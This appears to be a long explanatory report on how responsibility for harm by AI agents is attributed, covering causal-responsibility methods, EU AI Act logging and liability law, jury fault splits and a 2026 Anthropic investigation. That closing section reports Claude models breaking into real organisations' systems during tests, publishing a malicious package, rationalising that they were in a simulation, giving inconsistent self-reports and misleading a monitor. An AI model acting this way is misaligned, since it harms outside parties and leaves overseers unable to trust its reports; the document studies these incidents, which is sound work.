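Some other proposals put more emphasis on what agents knew. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) uses a causal model and an agent's beliefs to determine responsibility. It holds the agent responsible for an outcome only if the agent's action caused it and the agent was aware in some form that the action could have such consequences. A user who had no idea that clicking a button could place an unwanted order would fail the second condition. The paper extends this definition to degrees of responsibility and supports it by comparison with two earlier definitions.

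In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Qi, Schölkopf and Jin assess blame using what an agent would be expected to know instead of what it actually knows, so that a careless party can't benefit from its ignorance. Their method takes a causal model of how the human and the AI system interact, along with an expected level of knowledge for each, and measures how blameworthy each one is. Somebody has to decide how much an AI system, or a person relying on it, should be expected to know. The paper illustrates the method with two case studies.

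### The responsibility tensor

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, aim to divide responsibility among everyone involved in deploying an agent. They start with the causal contribution of each party $p$:

$$\kappa(p) = \Pr[\text{harm} \mid \text{actual run}] - \Pr[\text{harm} \mid \text{run without } p\text{'s decisions}]$$

A party's share of responsibility is proportional to $\kappa$ if a reasonably informed party in its role should have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for instance through certification or compensation schemes. These conditions determine the relative sizes of the parties' shares, but not how much is left for institutions.

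$\kappa$ is a probabilistic but-for test, so in the three-party case it is 1 for the developer and 0 for the operator and the user. If the developer could not have foreseen the harm, its share is also zero, and all responsibility is assigned to institutions, even if the operator and the user both knew exactly what they were letting through. Hu and colleagues intend their conditions to stop parties from escaping responsibility in complex systems, but parties can still escape it when the harm is overdetermined.

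The responsibility tensor is a table with three dimensions: the party, the harm, and the aspect of responsibility. Hu and colleagues suggest eight aspects, including law, morality, standards and professional practice. A weighted average over the aspects gives one number per party. For example, an operator that scores 0.2 on law and 0.6 on professional practice gets 0.40 if the two have equal weight, and 0.28 if law has a weight of 0.8 and practice 0.2. Hu and colleagues leave the weights to those who govern each field and argue that this makes disagreements about values visible.

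Their experiments tested a different part of the proposal, a monitor that estimates from the early steps of a run whether an agent is about to fail. It did much better than chance on four benchmarks. In a web-browsing example, they link a badly aimed search to the developer of the agent's search skill, and a detour to an outside search engine to the platform's operator. The risk of failure after the badly aimed search was 51 per cent. However, they don't put any numbers in the tensor. The monitor's warnings are also only correlations, since a step that often precedes failure may be a symptom of an earlier mistake.

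### Probabilistic Causal Impact

Since an exact search for actual causes soon has too many combinations to test, Urbaniak and colleagues replace it with random sampling in a method they call Probabilistic Causal Impact (PCI). The analyst supplies a causal model that can simulate counterfactuals, a list of suspects, a list of variables that may be held at their actual values, and probabilities for selecting from both lists and for choosing alternative values. To score one suspect, a program repeats these steps:

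1. Draw the random factors in the model.
2. Select a group of suspects that includes the one in question, and a set of other variables to hold fixed.
3. Run the model with the selected suspects at their actual values, and check that the outcome occurs.
4. Run it again with the same random factors but different values for those suspects, and check whether the outcome disappears.

In the simplest version, a repetition counts only if both checks succeed, and the score is based on the share of repetitions that count.

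The researchers applied this to a less rigid version of Alice's bank, which checks 20 per cent of women and 90 per cent of men and rejects everyone it does not check. These are the scores for her rejection:

| Method | Gender | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pearl's PNS | 0.045 | 0.180 |
| PCI, holding nothing fixed | 0.210 | 0.240 |
| PCI, sometimes holding the result of the credit check fixed | 0.263 | 0.199 |

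Gender ranks first only in the last row. The researchers consider that ranking correct because the bank never looked at Alice's credit. So the ranking depends on whether the analyst lists the credit check as something to hold fixed.

PCI scores also depend on which groups of suspects the program changes. In the three-party case, suppose the analyst treats all three acts as certain and holds nothing else fixed. If the program changes one suspect at a time, the harm disappears in every repetition for the flaw and in none for the permission or the approval. If it instead selects every possible group equally often, the figures are 1 for the flaw and 3/4 for each of the other two. A fourth suspect whose actions had no effect would then get 5/8, because many of the groups that include it also include a real cause. Scores from such groups are therefore safer for ranking suspects than for dividing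 a bill among them. Urbaniak and colleagues recommend checking whether the ranking stays the same as the groups get larger.

On a small artificial model in which the right verdicts were known, PCI passed all ten checks, including cases of overdetermination and pre-emption. On larger versions of the rock-throwing problem, an exact search reached its 60-minute limit at about 17 variables. PCI reached between 73 and 145 variables, and identified the right causes more than 85 per cent of the time up to about 60 variables. In a simulated epidemic, the but-for test could not distinguish between lockdown and masks. PCI assigned lockdown about twice as much responsibility for the outcome as masks, and ranked it first in 18 of 20 simulated worlds.

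The researchers also ran PCI on a commercial valuation model trained on millions of data points. PCI spread responsibility across many of the model's internal variables, while SHAP, a popular method that applies Shapley values to a model's predictions, concentrated it on a few. Nobody knows the correct division of responsibility for that model, so this test shows only that PCI can run at that scale. To use PCI on the financial assistant, an investigator would first need a causal model of the developer's, operator's and user's decisions, including how each responds to the others, and PCI offers no way to obtain one.

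## What the law requires to be recorded and how fault is divided

A judge or jury would divide the loss from the unauthorised transaction, probably without using any of these formulas. If nobody could prove the cause, rules of evidence would determine who loses. What the parties can prove depends on which records exist, and the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, specifies records that some companies must keep.

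### Logs under the AI Act

The Act's logging duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Many of these are covered by Annex III, which lists uses such as screening job applicants, scoring loan applicants and recognising faces. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer (called the operator so far), which uses it.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people spot risks and major modifications, and monitor the system in use. The text of *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu sets minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, any input that led to a match, and the people who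 verified the result. For other systems, Article 12 doesn't mention prompts, retrieved documents, model versions or random numbers. A company could therefore comply with a log that shows which steps took place but lacks the data an investigator needs to replay them.

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. If a job applicant complains after seven months, the employer may have lawfully deleted the logs.

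The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a technical standard, prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight and could fill in the details. Companies that follow an officially recognised standard are presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers, so the standard may matter more in practice than the wording of Article 12. While it remains a draft, companies have no settled list of what a log must contain.

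These duties probably would not apply to the financial assistant at all, because Annex III covers credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not investment advice.

### Duties to investigate and explain

Article 73 requires a provider to report a serious incident to the authorities once it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This restriction addresses a problem in the invented incident, where the supplier had updated its model before the regulator started work.

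Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses the output of an Annex III system to make a decision that significantly harms them. Systems that manage critical infrastructure are exempt. The deployer must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A bank that refuses a loan would have to tell the applicant how much its scoring system affected the decision, which could require a counterfactual test.

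The deployer may not have the information it needs to do this. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank on questions that a provider should answer before selling a recruitment system built on another company's language model. That provider is responsible for the finished system's compliance but may be unable to get the necessary technical information from the model's developer. The employer using the system and the rejected applicant then have even less information.

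### A right to an explanation without a duty to log

The EU postponed some of these duties shortly before they were due to start. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes made by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026. For Annex III systems, the dates are now as follows:

| Duty | Article | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build in automatic logging | 12 | 2 December 2027 |
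| Give deployers the information they need to interpret outputs | 13 | 2 December 2027 |
| Keep logs for at least six months | 19 and 26 | 2 December 2027 |
| Report and investigate serious incidents | 73 | 2 August 2026 |
| Explain individual decisions | 86 | 2 August 2026 |

The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists late standards and the slow creation of national authorities among the reasons for the delay. Mahale points out that the right to an explanation now applies more than a year before the logging and documentation requirements that could support one. A bank might have to explain a refusal in January 2027 even though the Act would not yet require it to keep any record of how its system reached the score.

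The gap may be smaller, but only because the right to an explanation may be weaker. For high-risk systems on the market before the deferred rules start, the amended Article 111(2) generally applies the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts a bank's existing scoring system from Article 86 as well as Article 12. The European Commission's *Article 12* page also shows that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the same chapter, in a section that the regulation deferred. A bank could therefore tell an applicant who asks for an explanation today that no system yet counts as high-risk.

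The exemption for existing systems will also continue after December 2027. A provider that lawfully sells one unit before that date can keep selling the same model without the required logging, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The amendments create one new way to preserve evidence. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, can order companies under its supervision to keep all data and documents it considers necessary, to give it access to their systems and to explain them. It can fine companies that refuse, but an order can't recover prompts that the software never stored. The office's supervision covers AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, among others.

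### When the claimant cannot prove the cause

A person who claims compensation normally has to prove that the defendant's fault or defective product caused the damage. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) uses a set of cases to show why this is difficult with AI systems, whose workings are opaque and whose behaviour is hard to predict. Proof is also harder because the defendant usually holds the weights and logs.

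The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) deals with this partly by shifting the burden of proof. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, note that it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Liability is strict, so the claimant doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. The claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but several rules help:

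- **Disclosure.** If the claimant shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- **Presumed defect.** The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
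- **Presumed causation.** If the claimant has established a defect and the damage is of a kind typical for it, the court presumes the causal link.
- **Excessive difficulty.** If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, for example because the technology is so complex, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, a causal link or both are likely.

Suppose an app that uses AI to calculate insulin doses recommends far too much, and the patient collapses. If the company refuses to disclose its logs, the court presumes that the app was defective. Because a collapse is typical of an overdose, it helps show that the defect caused the harm. If the company discloses everything and experts still can't explain the recommendation, the patient may succeed by showing that a defect was the likely cause.

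The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It might re-run the case with the alleged defect removed and show that the app still recommends the same dose. That evidence would be unreliable if the app had two defects, each enough to cause the overdose.

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. The new directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. The financial assistant's client therefore couldn't use it to recover the money lost in the unauthorised transaction.

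A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped that client. The Commission introduced it in 2022 for fault-based claims, including those against deployers. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. Under certain conditions, courts would also have presumed a link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output. The client would still have had to show that the output caused the loss, but would not have had to trace a careless permission setting or a poisoned example through the system. *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggested that this presumption could become a new legal standard. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and later did so. Such claims now depend on the ordinary rules of each member state.

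*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026, *PNAS*) recommends a similar presumption for the United States. If a system causes harm of a foreseeable kind, the company would have to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Hilbert separately discusses how the law divides responsibility when causes are uncertain, giving the example of compensation for radiation exposure, which pays a claimant once the exposure is as likely as not to have caused the harm.

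Courts can sometimes decide a case without tracing an output's origin. Oxford Law Blogs describes a Munich ruling against Google over its AI-generated search overviews. The court rejected the defence that users have a duty to verify the answers, because an overview that reads as complete gives no visible warning that it might be unreliable. The ruling didn't depend on which training text or search result had caused the error.

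### Percentages set by juries

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided fault between a driver and the maker of a driver-assistance system. In 2019, a Tesla with Autopilot engaged ran through a junction in Florida while the driver was reaching for his phone. It hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend.

Shortly after the crash, the car sent a record of it to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. Tesla said it could not find the record, but an expert for the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's computer. The plaintiffs used the data to show the jury what the car had detected before the impact.

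In August 2025, the jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to the driver, who had already settled, and 33 per cent to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

The split doesn't match any of the formulas in the previous section. If the driver's inattention and the system's failure were both necessary for the crash, each has a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley value of one half. The jury judged how badly each party had fallen short, which those formulas don't measure.

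After a jury divides fault, the outcome can still depend on whether the law treats two parties as one. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, the jury assigned 19 per cent of the fault to an employee and 45 per cent to the employer. The court added the shares because employers are legally responsible for their employees. The combined 64 per cent, unlike the employer's 45 per cent alone, passed the state's 60 per cent threshold for joint and several liability, which lets a claimant collect the full compensation from one defendant.

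No such rule automatically adds an AI system's share of fault to that of the company running it. In discrimination cases over decisions that certain automated systems materially influenced, a Colorado law passed in 2026 divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

### How people judge a chain of causes

Jurors bring their own intuitions about causes to these decisions. Carro and Lagnado's March 2026 paper, discussed earlier, reports five online studies about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. Participants read a short description and rated each party's contribution from 0 to 100.

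When a user asked the AI only to make money and the AI chose to hack accounts, participants in the first study gave the AI an average causal rating of 80 and the user 42. In another study, where the user ordered the hacking, participants gave the AI 62 and the user 82. But they thought the losses were about as unlikely without the AI as without the user, so their causal ratings reflected more than a but-for test.

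The researchers then had the AI give the order and a person carry out the hacking. The person scored 83 for blame and the AI 57. People blamed the human more whether the human gave the order or followed it, perhaps because they think a person is freer to refuse.

The final study described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants gave the user an average causal rating of 25, compared with 51 from another group that had read about a single AI system. The ratings didn't have to add up to a fixed total, so participants could rate both parts of the AI without lowering the user's rating. Splitting one cause into two also changes the Shapley value, so the way an expert describes the system can change both a formula's result and a jury's judgment.

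All five studies used versions of one story. The British and American participants gave individual ratings, whereas real jurors hear opposing arguments and deliberate together.

### Where blame goes when the AI cannot be liable

An AI system is not a legal person, so a jury can't assign it a share of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to the blame people would otherwise give it. Each of their 199 American participants judged two of four cases: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and the deletion of business data.

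1. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI system.
2. They divided it again after learning that an AI system can't bear legal fault.
3. They divided it a third time after learning how the law would turn their percentages into money, with a calculator that showed the result.

In the first round, 36 per cent of participants who passed the attention checks blamed the AI system in at least one case. Three of them gave identical answers for the leaked manuscript: 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. They reassigned the AI's 15 per cent in different ways. The last two columns show the consequences for a loss of $100,000 if each party bears only its own share:

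| Participant | Victim | Company | User | Victim can recover | Company pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Second | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

The first participant gave the AI's whole share of the blame to the company. The second scaled up everyone's share in proportion. The third blamed the victim and the user more than before, and the company less.

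In 73 per cent of the answers that had blamed the AI, some of its share moved to the victim, the user or both instead of to the company. A stricter count, which includes only increases beyond proportional scaling, gives 27 per cent. Which figure is the better measure depends on whether the company should answer for everything its system does, as an employer answers for an employee. The study had no group that divided the fault twice with the AI still included, so some of the shifts may only reflect respondents changing their minds.

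The third round tested rules with sharp thresholds. Under contributory negligence, for example, a victim who is even 1 per cent at fault recovers nothing, so a sympathetic juror might lower the victim's share to zero. Only 10 of 258 answers (3.9 per cent) crossed a threshold after participants learned of such a rule, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3 per cent) among participants who learned only rules without thresholds. No single rule had a statistically significant effect, although the four together slightly raised the share of findings favouring the victim.

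Participants who crossed a threshold never gave the money as their reason. One raised the company's fault from 10 to exactly 51 per cent, the point at which it could have to pay everyone's share, and justified this with an assumption that was not in the case. Another lowered the victim's fault from 50 to 49 per cent, just enough to preserve the victim's claim, and called it a small adjustment.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users that deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. A victim could collect from the company even if the jury had shifted blame to a user with no money. The proposal would not help victims who were blamed instead. In 24 per cent of the answers that had blamed the AI, blame shifted to the victim and none shifted to the user. The study does not cover how liability is divided between a model's developer and the company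 that deploys it, which the researchers expect the two to settle mainly by contract.

### Interpretability as evidence

Activation patching and similar methods could, in principle, replace some of these presumptions and intuitions with direct evidence. *Responsibility Attribution for AI-Mediated Damages with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Kästner, Cordes and Zech, 2024) proposes using research into models' internal mechanisms to attribute responsibility for damage. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) argues that explaining an AI system piece by piece doesn't reveal how it works as a whole, and that safety requires understanding the whole system.

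Grozdanovski (2024) found that the rules in the two EU liability proposals mainly help courts check whether a company complied with standards such as the AI Act. Grozdanovski argues that fair rulings also require explanations of how the system worked and why it made the harmful decision. For example, a company can keep perfect documentation and still sell a model that has been poisoned to favour one product.

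In the financial assistant's case, an expert with access to the fine-tuned weights could test whether the preference comes from them or from the retrieved document. That would help separate the developer's contribution from the firm's, but the evidence of whether either was careless is in test reports, warnings and emails.

Internal evidence might also help defendants more than claimants, because the developer holds the weights and can try many analyses before presenting one. In Mahale's study of a small model, two defensible analyses of the same behaviour led to different statements 73 per cent of the time, so a developer could probably find one that pointed away from its own training. A court could reduce this risk by giving an independent expert access to the model and having both sides agree on the analysis before anyone runs it. If the result still varied across reasonable settings,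 the court would have good reason to rely on the presumptions instead.

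## An investigation that combined transcripts, replay and internal evidence

In 2026, Anthropic investigated several of its Claude models, which had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had the models' weights, training records and transcripts of the runs, so it could read what the models had written, re-run their decisions and examine their activations. It published one explanation in July and a different one in September.

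### The first explanation

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) reports three incidents in six of those runs. The incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model.

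The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left a connection open. The models attacked real organisations as if they were part of the exercise. Mythos 5 went furthest, publishing a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". From the models' written reasoning, it concluded that they attacked real systems mostly because they believed everything they could reach was part of the exercise. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but then argued its way back to the view that it was in a simulation. Anthropic was encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself after recognising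 a real company, but warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

### A fourth incident and a second explanation

The first review identified the three incidents within a day of starting, but it relied on an AI-driven search that missed some relevant transcripts. Staff found them in August while assembling material for METR, which had agreed to discuss an outside review. These transcripts revealed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside party's machine in January 2026.

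Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, about 2 per cent, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Its success in finding the four known cases is some evidence that it works, but doesn't show how many unknown cases the first scan would miss.

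Anthropic's explanation had already begun to change by August 31, when it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). That document blamed two faults in the models as well as the security failure, but left open whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that their targets were real. The full assessment, published on September 9, calls the first fault biased reasoning, meaning that a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions. It calls the second recklessness, meaning that a model keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm.

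Anthropic also withdrew its earlier claims about what the models believed, because they were "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

### Testing the stated belief

To check Mythos 5's stated belief, Anthropic showed other copies of the model tool results from the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the conversation. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model's written reasoning clearly treated the results as such evidence only 1 per cent of the time. It treated them as part of a simulation 72 per cent of the time and did not address whether the system was real in the other 27 per cent.

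So Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence but mostly didn't during the incident. The gap probably overstates its bias, though, because the copies had to answer a direct question and had not received the prompt's false statement that there was no internet access. Some of the difference may come from the original model trusting its instructions.

Anthropic also stopped the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88 per cent of its answers. By action 250 of roughly 1,880, the figure had fallen to about 15 per cent, and it later dropped to nearly zero. It rose back to about 40 per cent after the software condensed the conversation for the second time, which suggests that the model's answers depended heavily on the text in its context.

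The answers also depended on who would read them. The model acknowledged possible harm 13 per cent of the time under ordinary questioning and 27 per cent when the question described the answer as a private note. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it switched to claiming complete certainty in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7 per cent. At least some of these contradictory answers can't have been honest reports of a belief, and research on self-reports had already cast doubt on such answers.

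Opus 4.7 was inconsistent in a different way. It said 89 per cent of the time that its target was a real company, and 75 per cent of the time that it had permission to access the system. When the researchers asked who had granted that permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model always conceded that the permission did not. This may show that it could have worked out the problem by itself, or only that a pointed question prompted it to back down.

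The written reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50 per cent when it couldn't. The July report had made a similar mistake by taking the model's account of its surroundings as a guide to what the model believed.

### Changing the evidence and running the model again

If a mistaken belief caused the attacks, correcting it should have stopped them. Anthropic tested this by editing the transcripts just before important decisions and resampling what the models did next:

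| Model | Change to the transcript | Replays that still acted outside the exercise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Technical signs that the system was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host was live on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing a long-established business | 67% |
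| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |

In the second row, the edit did change what Mythos 5 wrote. The share of replays in which it noted that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model acted as before. This is the strongest evidence against the July explanation, because the model's stated belief changed without a change in its actions. Only an unambiguous statement stopped the model from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22 per cent of replays.

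More evidence that the target was real had no effect on Opus 4.7, which already described it as real, but signs that the model lacked permission greatly reduced the attacks. In most of the remaining 23 per cent of replays, the model only read data.

The researchers also reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope. It stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40 per cent when three of its own turns came in between. It never stopped without a reminder. The researchers suspect that a model's recent actions create a kind of momentum, which may also have affected how it interpreted new evidence.

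The replays showed that the research model's decision to stop was one favourable draw, which the July report had treated as a sign of better judgement. When the researchers resampled from the point where the model had recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If it had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43 per cent of the time. If the chances were closely linked, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

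Recognising the company did matter, since the model never stopped when the researchers replaced the name with a fictional one. It always stopped when they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. But a neutral opening also raised the rate of stopping, from 5.5 to 14 per cent, so inserting text can affect the result even when the text is unrelated to whether the situation is real. Without the neutral opening for comparison, the researchers would have attributed the whole increase to the statement's content.

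These replays have other weaknesses. They usually kept the model's earlier harmful actions in the transcript, which may have encouraged it to continue. In replays of several turns, another Claude model invented the results of the tool calls, so a model that concluded it was in a simulation was correct.

### What the activations added

Anthropic also looked for doubts that Mythos 5 had not put into words. It applied a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into a written description, to the 234 actions where the model explicitly called the environment simulated in its reasoning. For 44 of them (19 per cent), the description indicated that the environment was real.

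A second tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word. The lens detected words such as "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of token positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2 per cent in a matched control.

In 103 of 2,430 answers that described the environment as simulated and the actions as harmless, the autoencoder repeatedly indicated that the model was rationalising. Anthropic considers this weak evidence of unstated doubt. The model was arguing for that position at the time, so the autoencoder may only have described the text. It can also produce false descriptions, and some true ones may mean little.

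Neither tool overwrites activations, as patching does, so even an accurate reading would not show that a hidden doubt affected the model's actions.

Despite the July mistake, Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. It also says it has the most confidence in results that compare conditions, such as the resampling experiments, because errors in the automated grading matter less there. The second judgement seems better founded for explaining the incidents, because the comparisons could have contradicted the models' accounts, and did so for Mythos 5.

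### The search for a cause in training

The replays show what could change the models' behaviour during a run, but not where that behaviour came from. Anthropic searched its training records for biased reasoning and found no single root cause. A classifier flagged mild forms of it in 3.4 per cent of Mythos 5's reinforcement-learning episodes early in training and 2.0 per cent late. The decline counts against the idea that training steadily encouraged such reasoning, although it is unclear how closely the mild forms relate to the incident.

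In about 0.025 per cent of episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. These cases were concentrated in computer-use tasks, some of which could not be solved as intended because of faults in the environment. The surroundings in these tasks really were simulated, so the model may have learned to assume it was in a simulation whenever it was uncertain.

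Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5. One included early exercises meant to teach the model to respect boundaries, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. The company released the version without them, partly because employees found it more usable, and now thinks it was a mistake to remove the exercises.

In a later experiment, researchers returned to a checkpoint from the middle of training and continued with a broader set of these exercises. The average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5 scored about 4.1. This suggests that more such training would have helped, but it doesn't show what caused the model to reason this way.

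### Knowing who acted and knowing why

Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, distinguish evidence that an agent acted from evidence about why it acted. The two accounts of the first three incidents agree on the first and differ on the second:

| Question | July 30 | September 9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which models acted? | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model | The same three |
| How did they reach real systems? | Through a misconfigured environment | Through a misconfigured environment |
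| Why did Mythos 5 continue? | It believed it was in a simulation | It interpreted evidence selectively and acted recklessly |
| Why did Opus 4.7 continue? | It assumed the company was part of the exercise | It made that assumption and almost never questioned it |
| What did the research model's stop show? | Possibly better judgement in newer models | Possibly a lucky outcome |

The transcripts linked each action to a particular model and run, so new evidence about motives could not change the finding of which model had acted. Anthropic still had to correct details of what happened. On September 10, it changed its statement that the research model had broken into several neighbouring systems, because the model had gained access to only one.

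The July report emphasised the misconfiguration, which was a cause. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. But the choice of model, which the report did not emphasise, mattered too. When researchers gave Claude Opus 5 the transcript up to the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Opus 5 never took the next step. These single-turn replays don't show what Opus 5 would have done over a whole run, but they suggest that either a sealed environment or a more cautious model could have prevented the harm.

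The September explanation may also explain less than it appears to. Lemieux and Abouzeid use "biased reasoning" and "recklessness" as names for patterns, not traits. If the evidence that a model is reckless is that it carried on despite the danger, calling it reckless doesn't explain why it carried on.

They put more weight on the situation, in which an agent has a goal, finds the permitted route blocked and has a forbidden one available. Some of Anthropic's results support this. When the researchers gave the research model a penalty-free way to abandon a broken task, the model always used it within four turns of finding its target down. The early Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but the command didn't work. But the situation alone can't explain why Opus 5 and Mythos 5 behaved so differently when given the same transcript.

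Investigators can agree on what a model did and still disagree about why. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, so a misconfigured connection can't explain those actions. The institute published its own report at the same time. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised they were being tested.

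### The missing outside review

Anthropic announced in September that METR would investigate all four incidents, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The initial agreement was for eight weeks and allowed an extension. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026, so the September explanation is still based on Anthropic's own work.

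METR has published two other reviews involving Anthropic, but neither investigated these incidents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's August risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) drew on much greater access, and the reviewers could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. An outside review of the incidents could therefore reach an independent verdict that readers would be unable to check.

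For now, Anthropic is the investigator, owns the models and the logs, and has a reputation at stake. It chose which moments to replay and how to word the questions. It relied heavily on language models to grade the answers and could not check every grade by hand. It released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check its interpretation of that run. They would need access to the same model to repeat the replays, and to its activations to repeat the internal analysis.

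The September account is less flattering to Anthropic than the July one, which is some reason to take it seriously. It also reports that newer models have improved and that training did not directly encourage biased reasoning, but these more favourable findings depend mostly on internal tests and records that outsiders can't examine. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. METR also wants them to determine whether specific reinforcement-learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour, which Anthropic's own search did not settle.
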